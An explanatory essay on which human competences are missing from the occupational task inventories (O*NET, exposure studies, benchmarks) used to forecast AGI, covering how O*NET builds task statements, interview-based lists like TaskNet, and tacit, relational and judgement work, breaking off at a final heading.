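# Which human competences are missing from the task inventories used to forecast AGI

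## What are task inventories, and how do they enter AGI forecasts?

A task inventory is a list of work tasks that researchers use to represent human work as a whole. The US government keeps one to describe occupations to job seekers and others. Economists have used such lists for more than twenty years to study how computers affect employment, and AI researchers now use them to estimate how much human work AI can do. Forecasters can use these estimates to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do most or all economically valuable human work. If the share of listed tasks that AI can do grows from one year to the next, they can extrapolate the trend to estimate when AGI will arrive.

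How reliable the forecast date is depends partly on the task inventory. Inventories omit much of what people do at work, and they often describe the tasks they include in only one sentence.

### Three kinds of inventory

The oldest inventories are occupational databases. The standard American one is O\*NET, which is funded by the US Department of Labor and draws on surveys of workers and occupation experts. Its basic unit is the task statement, a sentence that names an action and its object, such as "Supervise legal assistants." The current release has 18,838 task statements, and according to O\*NET's *Task Statements*, each belongs to exactly one occupation. O\*NET collects statements for 923 occupations, an average of about twenty per occupation.

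Exposure studies take a database like this and rate how AI could affect each task. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) used 19,265 task descriptions from an earlier O\*NET release. Human annotators and GPT-4, OpenAI's newest language model at the time, judged whether access to a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) would cut the time a person needs for each task. The paper estimated that about 15% of all US worker tasks could be done significantly faster at the same quality with a language model alone, and between 47% and 56% with software built on top of the model. Such a study produces a new inventory, the original list with a score for each task, so anyone who uses the scores also adopts the list.

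A benchmark suite replaces the judgement with a direct test of AI systems, using a fixed set of items and a scoring rule. Many benchmarks cover one field, such as software engineering. OpenAI built a much broader one in 2025, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Industry experts based the tasks on real work they had done, and the designers aimed to cover most of the work activities that O\*NET tracks for each occupation.

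The three kinds of inventory are less independent than they look. The exposure study scored O\*NET's task descriptions, and the benchmark used O\*NET to decide what counted as broad coverage, so a gap in O\*NET can carry over into both.

### Tasks, and what people need in order to do them

An occupation, such as lawyer, is a group of jobs that involve much the same work. A task is a unit of that work that produces an output, such as a drafted will or an answered question. Skills and abilities belong to the worker. *Data Sources and Limitations for Occupational Skills* describes O\*NET's scheme, in which skills are "developed capacities" that help a person learn. O\*NET's *Content Model Reference* defines abilities as "enduring attributes of the individual that influence performance". Reading comprehension counts as a skill and memorization as an ability.

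Competence is a broader term that covers whatever a person must be able to do for the work to succeed, whether or not it appears on any list. For example, a lawyer may read well and remember everything but still be unable to tell a frightened client, so that the client understands, that the law favours the other side.

O\*NET does hold information about things like this, but not in its task statements. Its *Data Dictionary* (2026) describes a separate file of "transferable skills", including negotiation, persuasion and social perceptiveness. In the dictionary's sample rows, which carry the code for farm equipment mechanics, eight analysts gave social perceptiveness an average importance of 2.75 on a five-point scale. That rating applies to the whole occupation, so it doesn't show which of the mechanic's tasks call for social perceptiveness or what goes wrong without it. A study that scores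 only task statements leaves the rating out entirely. Eloundou and colleagues did not count skills as items to be scored, but they later used O\*NET's skill ratings to see which skills went with high exposure (programming and writing) and which with low exposure (science and critical thinking).

### The task-based view of work

The practice of treating a job as a bundle of tasks comes from labour economics. *Tasks at Work* (2026), a chapter on technology and labour demand, counts *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) among the early works that used this approach to study inequality. Autor, Levy and Murnane wanted to know why firms that bought computers also hired more graduates. They started from what they called a "machine's-eye" view of work, in which a job is a series of things to get done, such as moving an object, performing a calculation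 or resolving a discrepancy. They then asked whether a computer could do each one.

In 2003, Autor and colleagues classified tasks by whether a programmer could write explicit instructions for a machine to follow. They called tasks "routine" if this was possible and "nonroutine" if it wasn't. To explain why some tasks were nonroutine, they quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "We can know more than we can tell." Most adults can drive through city traffic or read a scrawled cheque, yet nobody could state the rules for doing so well enough to program them. Autor and colleagues also separated manual tasks from analytic or interactive ones, which gave them four categories and a prediction for each. They expected computers to replace people in record-keeping and repetitive assembly, to have little effect on the work of janitors and truck drivers, and to make people more productive at medical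 diagnosis, persuading, managing others and legal writing.

The model behind these predictions fits on one line:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β, with β between 0 and 1

Here Q is output, L_R is routine labour, L_N is nonroutine labour and C is computer capital. Because C and L_R are added together, computers are perfect substitutes for routine workers, and the price of routine labour falls as computers get cheaper. Nonroutine labour multiplies the result, so a larger and cheaper supply of routine work makes each nonroutine worker worth more.

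Autor and colleagues tested this on job-content measures from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, O\*NET's predecessor, joined to census and survey data for 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s, routine work declined and nonroutine analytic and interactive work grew, mostly in the industries that adopted computers fastest. The model could account for 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated labour between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that came from changes in tasks within occupations whose names had stayed the same, which a list of job titles would not show.

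Later models kept the bundle of tasks but refined how the tasks combine. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews a version in which a firm gives each task to whichever is cheaper, a worker or a machine, but needs every task done before it has anything to sell. The paper compares this to a checklist on a car assembly line, where welding the chassis is no substitute for fitting the brakes. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) adds that the effect on wages depends on which tasks are automated. If machines take over a quarter of an occupation's tasks, a simple count is the same whichever tasks those are. But if they were the easy ones, the remaining work is more expert and wages rise, while if they were the expert ones, more people can do the remaining work and wages stay flat or fall.

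The 2003 argument held that a machine cannot do a task if nobody can write down the rules for it. That part of the argument is now weaker because, as Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, generative AI learns implicit rules from very large amounts of data, and so can automate mental work that used to count as nonroutine. AI may therefore have learned a competence from examples even if nobody can put it into words. Whether a competence is missing from the list and whether AI lacks it are separate questions that need separate evidence.

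### From a list to a forecast

One of the tasks that O\*NET OnLine's *Occupation keyword search* lists for lawyers illustrates how the forecasting works: "Interpret laws, rulings and regulations for individuals and businesses."

Once the statement is on the list, somebody has to judge AI against it. Singulariki, a website that joins O\*NET statements to public data about AI, lists the rating from Eloundou and colleagues as "E2" on its page *Interpret laws, rulings and regulations for individuals and businesses*. This rating means that a language model alone would not halve the time the task takes, but software built on top of one could. On the study's intermediate measure, the task scores half a point out of one. A benchmark maker would instead write a test case, perhaps with a short set of facts about a company, the text of a regulation and a marking scheme for the advice.

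Researchers then add up the task ratings within each occupation. Singulariki lists 22 rated tasks for lawyers, so if every task had equal weight, half a point on this task would add about 2.3 percentage points to the occupation's exposure. Researchers get figures for the economy by summing over occupations, weighting each by its number of workers. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that around 80% of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% at least half.

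Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when anyone would develop or adopt the technology. They treated exposure as a sign of possible economic impact, without separating tools that help workers from tools that replace them. Autor and Thompson complain that economists "habitually equate" exposure with job loss. OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework* calls exposure alone "too blunt" to find the jobs that AI may affect first, and combines it with measures of whether the work needs a human and how demand responds to price. Even so, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics now publishes four categories of AI exposure to complement its job projections for 2025 to 2035, though it calls any effect of AI on employment highly uncertain.

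To turn a total into a date, a forecaster needs either the same measurement at several points in time or a guess at how fast the total will grow. Extending the trend assumes that the task list will keep describing the work, which the finding about unchanged job titles gives some reason to doubt. It also assumes that AI will become able to do the remaining tasks at roughly the same pace as the ones it can already do.

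The last step is to decide what total would count as AGI. The best-known definition is in OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To check whether AI has met this definition, someone would have to establish the total amount of work, weigh each piece by its economic value, perhaps using wages or hours, and compare AI with humans on each piece. The charter doesn't specify how to do any of this, and it doesn't require O\*NET or any other particular list, but anyone making the check would need something like an inventory.

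OpenAI has also made a promise that depends on an AGI forecast. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start to help. The charter's example of "close" is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, keeps the mission of making AGI benefit everyone and offers no new definition of AGI.

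Economists who model growth use a stricter definition. In the models that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues review, AGI means that *all* jobs can eventually be automated. The share of income going to workers can hold steady as more jobs become automatable, provided technology does not advance too fast, and it collapses only under AGI. OpenAI's definition requires only "most" work, so a forecaster using it could leave out a modest amount of difficult work and still get the date right. Under the economists' definition, a single kind of work that AI cannot do is enough to delay AGI, even if no inventory lists it.

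### Omitted work and under-described work

A task inventory can mislead by leaving work out. Sometimes whole groups of workers are missing. The employment data that Eloundou and colleagues used, for example, mainly cover documented employees in the formal economy, so they largely miss the self-employed. An inventory can also omit part of a job. Suppose two directors of a company give their lawyer conflicting instructions. Somebody has to notice the conflict and get the directors to agree before it is worth interpreting a regulation for the company. O\*NET's statements for lawyers include advising clients, negotiating settlements of civil disputes and supervising legal assistants, but none obviously covers resolving a disagreement between the directors.

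A list can also name a task but leave out what doing it well requires. About 98% of lawyers surveyed called "Interpret laws, rulings and regulations" relevant to their job, according to Singulariki. That description covers both answering a tenant's question about a deposit and advising a bank on a rule that no court has yet tested. To advise the bank, the lawyer may need to work out which facts it has not mentioned, and how much risk it can bear if the advice turns out wrong.

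Usage data hint at how much one task statement can cover. Anthropic matches real conversations with its Claude models to O\*NET tasks. Singulariki reports that only 18% of the use matched to this statement was work-related, and that in 73% of the conversations people asked the AI to explain or teach something. Most of this looks like members of the public trying to understand the law. That is probably valuable to them, but it is weak evidence about whether AI can do what the bank is paying for.

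The two faults cause different errors in a forecast. When an inventory omits work, the total is wrong, and "60% of tasks" means 60% of something smaller than the job. When it describes work in too little detail, the total is unaffected but the individual scores become unreliable, since a rater who pictures the tenant will mark the task as easier than one who pictures the bank. Adding more statements would help with omissions but would do little to fix a statement that means too many things.

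## How does an occupational database decide what counts as a task?

O\*NET's staff draw up a list of tasks for each occupation, ask people who know the job to rate them, and add tasks that those people write in. Any of these steps can leave out part of the work.

### From the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* to O\*NET

The US Department of Labor first published the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* in 1939 to help public employment offices match job seekers to vacancies. For later editions, job analysts visited workplaces, watched people work and wrote a short but detailed description of each job. *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon, 2026) extracted 114,873 task entries from the 1977 edition, under 12,374 occupation codes.

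O\*NET replaced the dictionary in 1998 and sorted work into far fewer occupations. Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon extracted 20,024 task entries under 974 occupation codes from its 2018 release. The average number of entries per occupation rose from 9 to 21, but the total fell by more than four-fifths.

Much of that fall may come from merging task statements rather than dropping them. When Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon compared statements by hand, they often found that a broad statement had absorbed a narrow one, or that two statements described the same activity in different words. For example, they matched "Counts bananas" with "Counts or weighs and bundles items", although a standard measure of text similarity scores the pair below 0.6 out of 1. Such matches suit economists who want to follow a task across forty years, but they are less useful for judging whether a machine can do the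 work, because counting bananas and bundling assorted items are different problems.

### Who rates the tasks, and how

Analysts draft O\*NET's task lists from earlier entries and other descriptions of the occupation. Each statement starts with a verb, followed by what the worker acts on and sometimes a tool or purpose. For example, one statement for human factors engineers, who fit equipment and workplaces to the people using them, is "Collect data through direct observation of work activities or witnessing the conduct of tests."

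O\*NET then sends the draft to people who know the job. For most occupations, it samples workplaces likely to employ them, then workers within those workplaces. If the workers are too few or too hard to find, it turns to "occupational experts", such as experienced practitioners and supervisors. The statement about direct observation is based on answers from 20 respondents, and O\*NET lists the source as occupational experts.

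Professional associations help to find these experts. *Opportunity to Collaborate with the O\*NET Data Collection Program* (2025), a notice from ACRP, an association for people who run clinical trials, offered the chosen experts a $40 gift code and a certificate. It described the exercise as "a vital step toward gaining federal recognition" for the profession. Wanting that recognition is a decent reason to volunteer, but it could also encourage people to describe the most professional parts of the job and leave out the chores.

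The questionnaire first asks whether each task is relevant to the respondent's job. If it is, the respondent rates its importance from 1 to 5 and says how often it comes up. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) lists the seven possible answers on frequency, which run from "Yearly or less" to "Hourly or more". O\*NET turns the answers into two figures that determine the task's label:

- Relevance is the percentage of respondents who say the task is part of their job.
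- Importance is the average rating among the respondents who do the task.

A task is "core" if its relevance is at least 67% and its importance is at least 3. The other rated tasks are "supplemental".

Suppose 30 people answer. If 18 of them do a task and all 18 give it the top importance rating, its relevance is 60% and O\*NET labels it supplemental. If 27 of them do another task and rate its importance 3.1 on average, O\*NET labels it core. The label depends on both how many people do a task and how important they rate it. It doesn't depend on how often they do it, so a task done once a year can still be core.

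AI researchers use these ratings in different ways. *GDPval* (2025), which describes OpenAI's benchmark of 1,320 occupational tasks, counts core and supplemental tasks equally when calculating an occupation's share of tasks. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) matches published configurations for AI agents to occupational tasks and weights each task by its importance. It therefore excluded the 846 of O\*NET's 18,797 task statements that had no importance rating, along with 26 occupations that had no rated tasks.

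### How a write-in answer becomes a task

Respondents can also write in tasks that they think the list lacks. *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O\*NET System* (Klein, Pontikes and colleagues, 2025) describes how the programme now handles these answers. Reviewers use them to decide whether the occupation needs a new task, and language-processing software does some of the review steps that people used to do. If the reviewers draft a new statement, O\*NET includes it in later surveys, where workers and experts rate its relevance, importance and frequency. The 2025 revision was meant to make the process more efficient and yield more new tasks.

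In the meantime, the statement appears in a separate O\*NET file, *Emerging Tasks*, which has 328 rows, each marked "New" or "Revision". One of the new tasks, for fitness trainers, is "Adjust workout programs and provide variations to address injuries or muscle soreness", which came from an occupational expert in August 2025. Trainers were surely doing this long before 2025, so a task can be listed as "emerging" simply because it is new to O\*NET.

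The file is less than 2% as long as the main list, and some of its rows only reword existing tasks. The main list had 18,796 statements in release 29.0, and O\*NET counted the same number after the content update in release 30.1. New work doesn't appear to be entering the list rapidly, although many statements could have been replaced without changing the total.

The procedure is also demanding for respondents, who have just rated twenty or so tasks and then have to notice that something is missing, decide that it counts as part of the job, and describe it. O\*NET used to publish a column showing how many workers had written in each emerging task, but removed it in release 29.0.

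### What drops out

Rare work can mean work that few people in an occupation do, or work that many of them do occasionally. O\*NET tends to label tasks of the first kind supplemental, if its analysts list them at all. It has no rule against occasional tasks, but researchers who use the database sometimes exclude them. *Future of Work with AI Agents* kept only tasks in computer-based occupations that workers do more than once a month and can finish on a computer. These filters, along with a check for missing labels, cut 18,796 task statements to 2,131. Closing the annual accounts would fail the monthly test, and so would handling a product recall, even though a company may depend on someone being able to do it.

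O\*NET assigns every task statement to one occupation, which makes shared work awkward to record. Analysts can easily list the tasks that distinguish a dental hygienist, but they can also easily omit covering for an absent colleague or explaining to a new recruit how the office really runs, because these tasks belong to no particular occupation. The database does include some shared work. Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon found that interpersonal tasks were spread across more occupations in 2018 than in 1977, and that cognitive tasks had become the most occupation-specific kind.

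*The Delegation Divide* (2026), an index of how far people could delegate tasks to AI agents, gives a task listed under several occupations the same rating in each and varies only its weight. This is a problem because the work described by the same sentence may be harder in one occupation than in another.

Informal work can be left out for a different reason. Respondents to an official survey about their occupation will probably think of duties that an employer would recognise. A worker who calls in a favour to get a part delivered early may save the week's production, but may not think of the call as a task.

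New work enters an occupational database only after the next survey, and sometimes only after a new occupation is created for it. In 2024, ACRP asked the Bureau of Labor Statistics to create a detailed code for clinical researchers, for a possible revision in 2028. Until an occupation has a code, official statistics count its workers under another category, which may be a catch-all. *GDPval* found 47 such "All Other" categories with no task statements, among them "Teaching Assistants, All Other". Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs* argues more broadly that standard labour statistics are poor at capturing jobs created by new technologies.

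The remaining problem is that a task statement's verb and object suit work that produces something, such as a contract or a weld, much better than they suit noticing, waiting or holding back. A good manager may help a new employee most by leaving a mistake alone for an afternoon so that the employee finds it. An analyst could write "Refrain from correcting subordinates", but that would be a strange item to rate for frequency, and it would leave out the important part, knowing when to hold back.

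### What O\*NET records outside the task list

O\*NET does collect some information about such things. According to *Data Sources and Limitations for Occupational Skills*, the programme collects 277 descriptors of each occupation, in six domains. Analysts filled in the first values, and surveys of workers and experts have since updated them. The descriptors include abilities, skills and broad work activities, one of which is "Resolving Conflicts and Negotiating with Others". That would cover the lawyer who has to get a client company's two directors to agree. O\*NET also records how often people in an occupation have to deal with someone angry or unpleasant.

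These ratings, like the social perceptiveness score for farm equipment mechanics, apply to whole occupations rather than single tasks. They also average over people whose jobs differ a lot, such as a lawyer practising alone in a small town and one in the tax department of a large firm.

Many AI studies leave out the ratings. *The Delegation Divide* compares earlier measures of AI and work. Several, including the exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues, rate tasks. One index from 2021 rates O\*NET's 52 abilities instead, but it misses social perceptiveness, which O\*NET classifies as a skill. There can be good reasons to use task statements. *Who Delegates to AI?* uses them because the agent configurations it studies also specify separate tasks, so the two can be compared directly.

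Grouping tasks into broader categories doesn't recover the omitted work. *Working with AI* (2025) describes a hierarchy in which O\*NET's roughly 19,000 tasks feed into about 2,000 detailed work activities, then 332 intermediate ones and 41 general ones. The study measures AI at the intermediate level, and combines O\*NET's task ratings with employment data to estimate how often Americans do each activity. Tasks connect these activities to occupations, so if none of an occupation's listed tasks involves calming people down, the corresponding activity gets no weight for that occupation.

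The European Commission's classification, ESCO (European Skills, Competences, Qualifications and Occupations), instead links each occupation to skills and areas of knowledge, marked as essential or optional. One skill can belong to many occupations, which makes shared work easier to record. But experts choose the links, and ESCO has no equivalent of O\*NET's survey ratings for importance and frequency. Most of its skills are also short verb phrases, so it has the same grammatical problem. *Old Maps, New Terrain* (2025) argues that both systems fit actual work less and less well as generative AI spreads.

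Job adverts are another possible source. *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander, 2025) uses a large collection of them to produce public labour-market data in O\*NET's terms. Adverts appear faster than surveys, but they describe what an employer hopes to get from a recruit, which may differ from what the recruit ends up doing.

### Building the list from interviews

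Wang, Haupt and colleagues (2026), in *TaskNet*, built task lists from workers' own accounts of their days. *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes the steps. An interview system collected accounts from 132 workers in six occupations, and software put them into a standard form, which gave 2,726 task reports. The researchers then combined reports that described the same work and ended up with 202 statements that analysts at the O\*NET Center accepted, though these may not all be in the public database now.

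A separate group of 318 people in the same occupations rated the statements for relevance and importance. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* reports 7,923 ratings, about 25 per person.

When the researchers compared their statements with O\*NET's, 79 had no counterpart and 58 refined an existing description. By subtraction, the other 65 covered ground that O\*NET had already described well enough. The researchers also tested both lists against reports from workers whose interviews had played no part in building TaskNet, and against employers' job postings. These are the figures that EconoTimes gives:

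| | TaskNet | O\*NET |
|---|---|---|
| Statements for the six occupations | 202 | 118 |
| Share of tasks covered in other workers' reports | 89% | 79% |
| Share of activities covered in job postings | 72.5% | 70.2% |

O\*NET's short list, compiled by a much older method, still covers 79% of what workers reported. TaskNet cuts the uncovered share from 21% to 11%. Some of that improvement probably comes from length, since TaskNet has 71% more statements and a longer list of real tasks will usually match more reports. Comparing lists of equal length would show how much of the gain comes from interviewing.

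The job postings are a useful check because they come from neither project. The other workers' reports were produced with the same kind of interview and the same software as TaskNet, which may give TaskNet an advantage. Its lead is 10 points against those reports but only 2.3 against the postings. Part of the larger lead could be an artefact of the method. It could equally be that workers describe work in interviews that employers never advertise, in which case postings are the wrong place to look for it. The coverage figures fit both explanations, which have quite different implications for O\*NET.

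TaskNet also has gaps. It matched only 75% of O\*NET's 118 tasks for these occupations, leaving about 30 unmatched. Some of these may be obsolete, and others may be too uncommon to show up in 22 interviews. If one worker in twenty does a task, the chance that none of 22 randomly chosen workers does it is 0.95²², or about 32%, so even perfectly thorough interviews would miss about a third of such tasks. Merging TaskNet with O\*NET would probably produce a better list than either one alone.

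Phil Lewis of the National Center for O\*NET Development is an author of both *TaskNet* and the 2025 report on emerging tasks, so the two projects are not rivals. The programme deserves credit for helping to look for its own gaps, but the overlap also means that the analysts' acceptance of the 202 statements is not an entirely independent check.

### What kind of work was missing?

The best-described examples are tasks that AI has created or changed. EconoTimes cites a research post by Mercor, which recruits experts to train and test AI models. In the post, Mercor attributes five tasks to the adoption of AI, including designing prompts and evaluating AI systems in software engineering, and reviewing AI-generated material in legal work.

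Five is a small part of the 137 statements that TaskNet added or refined. The others could be older work missing from O\*NET, work that is new for some other reason, or finer descriptions of work that O\*NET covers only loosely. The figure of 79 counts all of these together, so it can't be used as a count of tacit or interpretive competences.

The categories also overlap. Reviewing an AI's legal draft is a new task, but doing it well also takes interpretation, because the reviewer may have to recognize that a case exists and is correctly quoted but still doesn't support the argument. Counting the task only as "new" would obscure this interpretation, which is the hardest part to describe. A task's absence from O\*NET also doesn't establish whether AI can do it. When the researchers recalculated AI exposure with the fuller lists, some estimates went up and others went down.

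### Can an interview find what workers cannot say?

An interview leaves more room than a questionnaire for tasks that are informal or that everyone in the office shares, because the worker describes a day instead of checking a list. The interviewer can also ask what happened next.

Interviewing still depends on what people can say. Polanyi's point that we know more than we can tell applies to an interview as much as to a program. A nurse may well report that she watches for patients who are getting worse, and this puts a task on the list. If the interviewer asks how she can tell, she may say that the patient "just looked wrong". The competence lies in recognizing whatever she saw, which her answer doesn't describe. Interviews are therefore much better for adding missing tasks than for filling in thin descriptions.

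Later steps remove some of what workers said in the interview. Suppose one worker describes soothing a supplier who was insulted by an email, and another describes talking a customer out of cancelling an order. Combining their reports might produce "Maintain relationships with suppliers and customers". This statement is accurate and would probably be rated as relevant, but a reader couldn't recognise either incident from it. Nordqvist notes that the accuracy of this AI-assisted processing needs continued evaluation.

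The coverage test has the same limit, because it compares a list based on some workers' reports with the reports of other workers. A competence that nobody mentions would be missing from both and would not lower the score. The 89% therefore measures coverage only of the work that people can report.

Watching people work would avoid part of this problem. The dictionary's analysts did it, and O\*NET's own entry for human factors engineers recommends it. An observer might see the nurse stop at one bed and walk past the next, and could ask her why on the spot. But observation is slow and expensive, it works badly for a lawyer who spends the morning reading, and somebody still has to write a sentence about what they saw.

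## Which human competences do task statements leave out?

A task statement names an action, but it usually leaves out how the worker knew that the action was called for, what doing it well involves, and what has to happen between one action and the next. At least seven kinds of competence tend to go missing as a result:

- **Tacit knowledge:** knowledge that shows in performance but that its holder cannot fully put into words.
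- **Interpretation and problem framing:** working out what a vague request means and which problem to solve.
- **Articulation work:** the coordinating, adjusting and repairing that makes separate tasks fit together.
- **Relational work:** gaining trust, negotiating and reading people.
- **Open-ended judgement:** choosing goals, knowing when to stop, and having the taste to tell good work from passable work.
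- **Answering for the result:** being able to stand behind the work, explain it and take the blame if it goes wrong.
- **Local learning:** getting to know one particular workplace over months.

These competences overlap, and one phone call to an unhappy client may require most of them. They are still worth separating because task statements leave them out for different reasons.

### What the manual prescribed and what the technicians did

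Some of the best evidence comes from a study of photocopier technicians. In the mid-1980s Julian Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in California, took a three-week course on one of the company's machines and then studied its service technicians. He published the results in 1996 as a book, *Talking About Machines*, and Brand retells much of it in *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*.

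*Design by Anecdote* (Orr and Crowfoot, 1992) reports that, officially, the company's technicians only needed to know how to read and use hand tools. The service manual was supposed to direct everything else. For diagnosis, it contained decision trees in which the technician ran a test and then, depending on the result, replaced a part or turned to another tree. Engineers and managers wrote the manuals without the field technicians. Orr thought management wanted it that way, because a company that controls the knowledge needed for a job can hire cheaper people to do it.

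The technicians' work often started with the customer. About half the problems came from misuse, such as loading paper with the curl facing the wrong way, and the technicians had a saying, "Don't fix the machine, fix the customer." They taught customers to notice where the paper stopped and at what point in the cycle the trouble began, so that the next report would be more useful. Orr watched one technician begin a call by going through the rubbish for spoiled copies, which showed a different fault from the one the customer had reported.

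The manual could be useless for harder faults. One involved the dicorotrons, four parts that managed the electrical fields used in copying. A short circuit in one of them used to burn out a circuit board, so Xerox redesigned the board to survive it. After the upgrade, the same short circuit crashed the machine and produced error code E053, which had many possible causes. For E053, the manual listed components to replace, but the dicorotrons weren't among them. A technician could replace everything on the list and the machine would still crash. But if the technician kept running it until it failed again, a second code, F066, occasionally appeared, and the manual's entry for F066 directed the technician to the dicorotrons.

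One senior technician and a colleague spent four hours chasing this fault. He then told the story to the others, who could now look for F066 themselves. Orr called such accounts "war stories" and found that technicians used them to keep up with faults that had emerged since the manual was written. The technicians ate together whenever they could, partly to swap these stories. In most of the hard diagnoses Orr observed, they already had the relevant facts and solved the problem by reinterpreting them, which was easier with a second person.

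Little of this appeared in the company's records, which tracked calls taken, calls closed, time to close them and parts used. Many people at headquarters took Orr's study as evidence that technicians were wasting paid time chatting. The technicians didn't always think of the talk as work either. When Orr and Crowfoot planned to give some of them radios for consulting each other, the technicians first thought of using the radios as telephones, but they saw the point of talking more to each other once somebody suggested it. If a questionnaire had asked them to write in missing tasks, they might well have left out "discuss faults with colleagues".

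This evidence comes from one company, forty years ago, with unusually unreliable machines. But in *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice*, Brown and Duguid (1991) drew on several workplace studies to conclude that the ways people work "usually differ fundamentally" from the descriptions in manuals and job descriptions. Gaps in a task inventory are harder to notice than errors in a manual. Some of the copier manual's instructions were wrong, whereas a task statement such as "Repair photocopiers" gives no instructions, so it remains true however the technician does the repair.

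### Tacit knowledge

Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell rests on an argument about attention. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) argues that a skilled person attends to the whole performance while relying on its parts, and cannot attend to a part and rely on it at the same time. A batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball will miss. Recognition works the same way. The British police of the time had a file of 550 facial features from which witnesses could assemble a likeness, but the picture was still only one clue among others.

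Polanyi also cites experiments in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to expect a shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked which they were. This is a problem for any inventory that depends on asking workers, including one built from interviews, like TaskNet, because workers may sincerely give a wrong answer or have no answer at all.

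Polanyi accepts that motion studies can identify movements in a skill that a worker couldn't describe. But a learner who has mastered each movement still has to discover the knack of coordinating them, and a teacher's instructions succeed only if the learner makes an intelligent effort to supply what they leave out.

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks that Polanyi's single term covers three things, which Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, separates by what stands in the way of putting them into words:

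- *Relational* tacit knowledge is unspoken for no deep reason. Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to be told. Collins found a lot of it among scientists learning to build a new kind of laser.
- *Somatic* tacit knowledge is what a body can do, such as balance on a bicycle. Collins thinks science can in principle spell it out.
- *Collective* tacit knowledge comes from living in a society and sharing its standards. Collins sees no way, at present, to make it explicit.

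A baker usually needs all of these. Collins argues that machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how much variation in the finished bread is acceptable, because that depends on shared standards. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) objects that Collins's evidence shows only that people learn such things by dealing with one another, which does not require any knowledge belonging to a group. The dispute matters for sociology but makes little difference to a task inventory, because new bakers learn the standard from other people on either view.

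Collins's division matters for how far an inventory can be improved. A patient analyst could record relational knowledge, just as someone could have added the dicorotrons to the manual's entry for E053. A longer list would help much less with somatic or collective knowledge, which would still be implicit in a verb such as "bake".

### Interpretation and problem framing

In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), Donald Schön distinguished solving a problem from setting one. In his example, engineers have well-tested methods for building a road, but deciding which road to build involves geography, money and politics, and does not reach them as a well-defined problem. They have to decide what to count as the problem before they can apply any of their methods.

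The same thing happens on a smaller scale with written rules. Suchman (1983), an anthropologist who also worked at Xerox's research centre, argued that office procedures are always incomplete, and that trying to complete them is "an endless task". Part of following a procedure is working out what it means in the case at hand. Suppose a clerk has to pay every invoice that matches an order, and half the goods on one invoice were delivered to the wrong building. The clerk must decide whether this counts as a match. Another rule could cover split deliveries, but other cases would arise that the rules didn't cover.

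A statement such as "Process invoices for payment" omits the earlier step of recognising that the situation calls for processing an invoice rather than, say, complaining to the supplier. Polanyi goes further and holds that how any statement bears on experience "can only be known tacitly". If he is right, even a very detailed inventory would need a reader who could tell which entry applied.

### Articulation work

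The sociologist Anselm Strauss, who studied hospitals with several colleagues, coined the term "articulation work". A patient may need a scan, a change of medication and a session with a physiotherapist. Each is somebody's task, but somebody also has to put them in a workable order and rearrange everything when the scanner breaks down. Strauss argued that dividing work into tasks creates this further work of fitting the tasks together.

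*Future of Work with AI Agents* quotes an art director who spent a lot of time on internal meetings, held "just to make sure everyone's on the same page", and on keeping in touch with artists, who each preferred a different messaging app. This coordination made other people's work go smoothly but left no visible product of its own.

Task inventories record some coordination, such as financial managers coordinating the approval or rejection of loans in O\*NET, but they easily miss the kind that everyone in an office shares. AcaWiki's *Making Work Visible* summarises a 1995 article in which Suchman took up the wider problem that scholars of work know little about how people do their work.

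### Relational work

Each of Orr's technicians looked after a group of customers and was protective of them. The technicians worried more about the social damage a colleague might do in their territory than about damage to the machines, perhaps because damage to a machine was easier to repair. They usually phoned ahead to say when they would arrive, and Orr and Crowfoot thought this call might matter more to the customer than the actual arrival time.

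Task statements for technical work usually name a thing and tend to leave out the person who owns it, who may be angry or embarrassed about it. "Trace lost, delayed, or misdirected baggage for customers", from O\*NET's list for ticket agents, reads like a database search. Yet when the *Future of Work with AI Agents* survey asked workers how much they wanted AI to do this task for them, their average answer was 1.5 out of 5, tied for the lowest score of any task. They may have been thinking of the passenger at the desk. But they may also have been worried about their jobs, and only a few people rated each task, so the score is weak evidence.

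Even task statements that mention the other person describe a single encounter. Trust builds over many encounters between two particular people, so a replacement with the same skills can't simply take it over.

### Open-ended judgement

An editor in the same survey described going through a client's brochure again and again "until we've spent enough time and got it perfect". The editor had no rule for deciding when that was. A mathematician saw coming up with the problem as part of the work, and thought the interesting question about AI was whether it could propose something new, rather than solve problems that people had crafted for it.

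Task statements rarely include a standard for how good the work must be or how much of it is enough. O\*NET's list for graphic designers includes "Review final layouts and suggest improvements, as needed", and nearly all of the judgement in that task lies in deciding when improvements are needed and what they should be. A designer with poor taste could review every layout, suggest improvements to each, and still be doing the task as described.

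Judgement about goals is even harder to record. An analyst can list "Plan the contents of publications" as an editor's task, but that does not cover deciding to close a magazine that has lost its purpose. Such a decision makes several of the listed tasks unnecessary.

### Answering for the result

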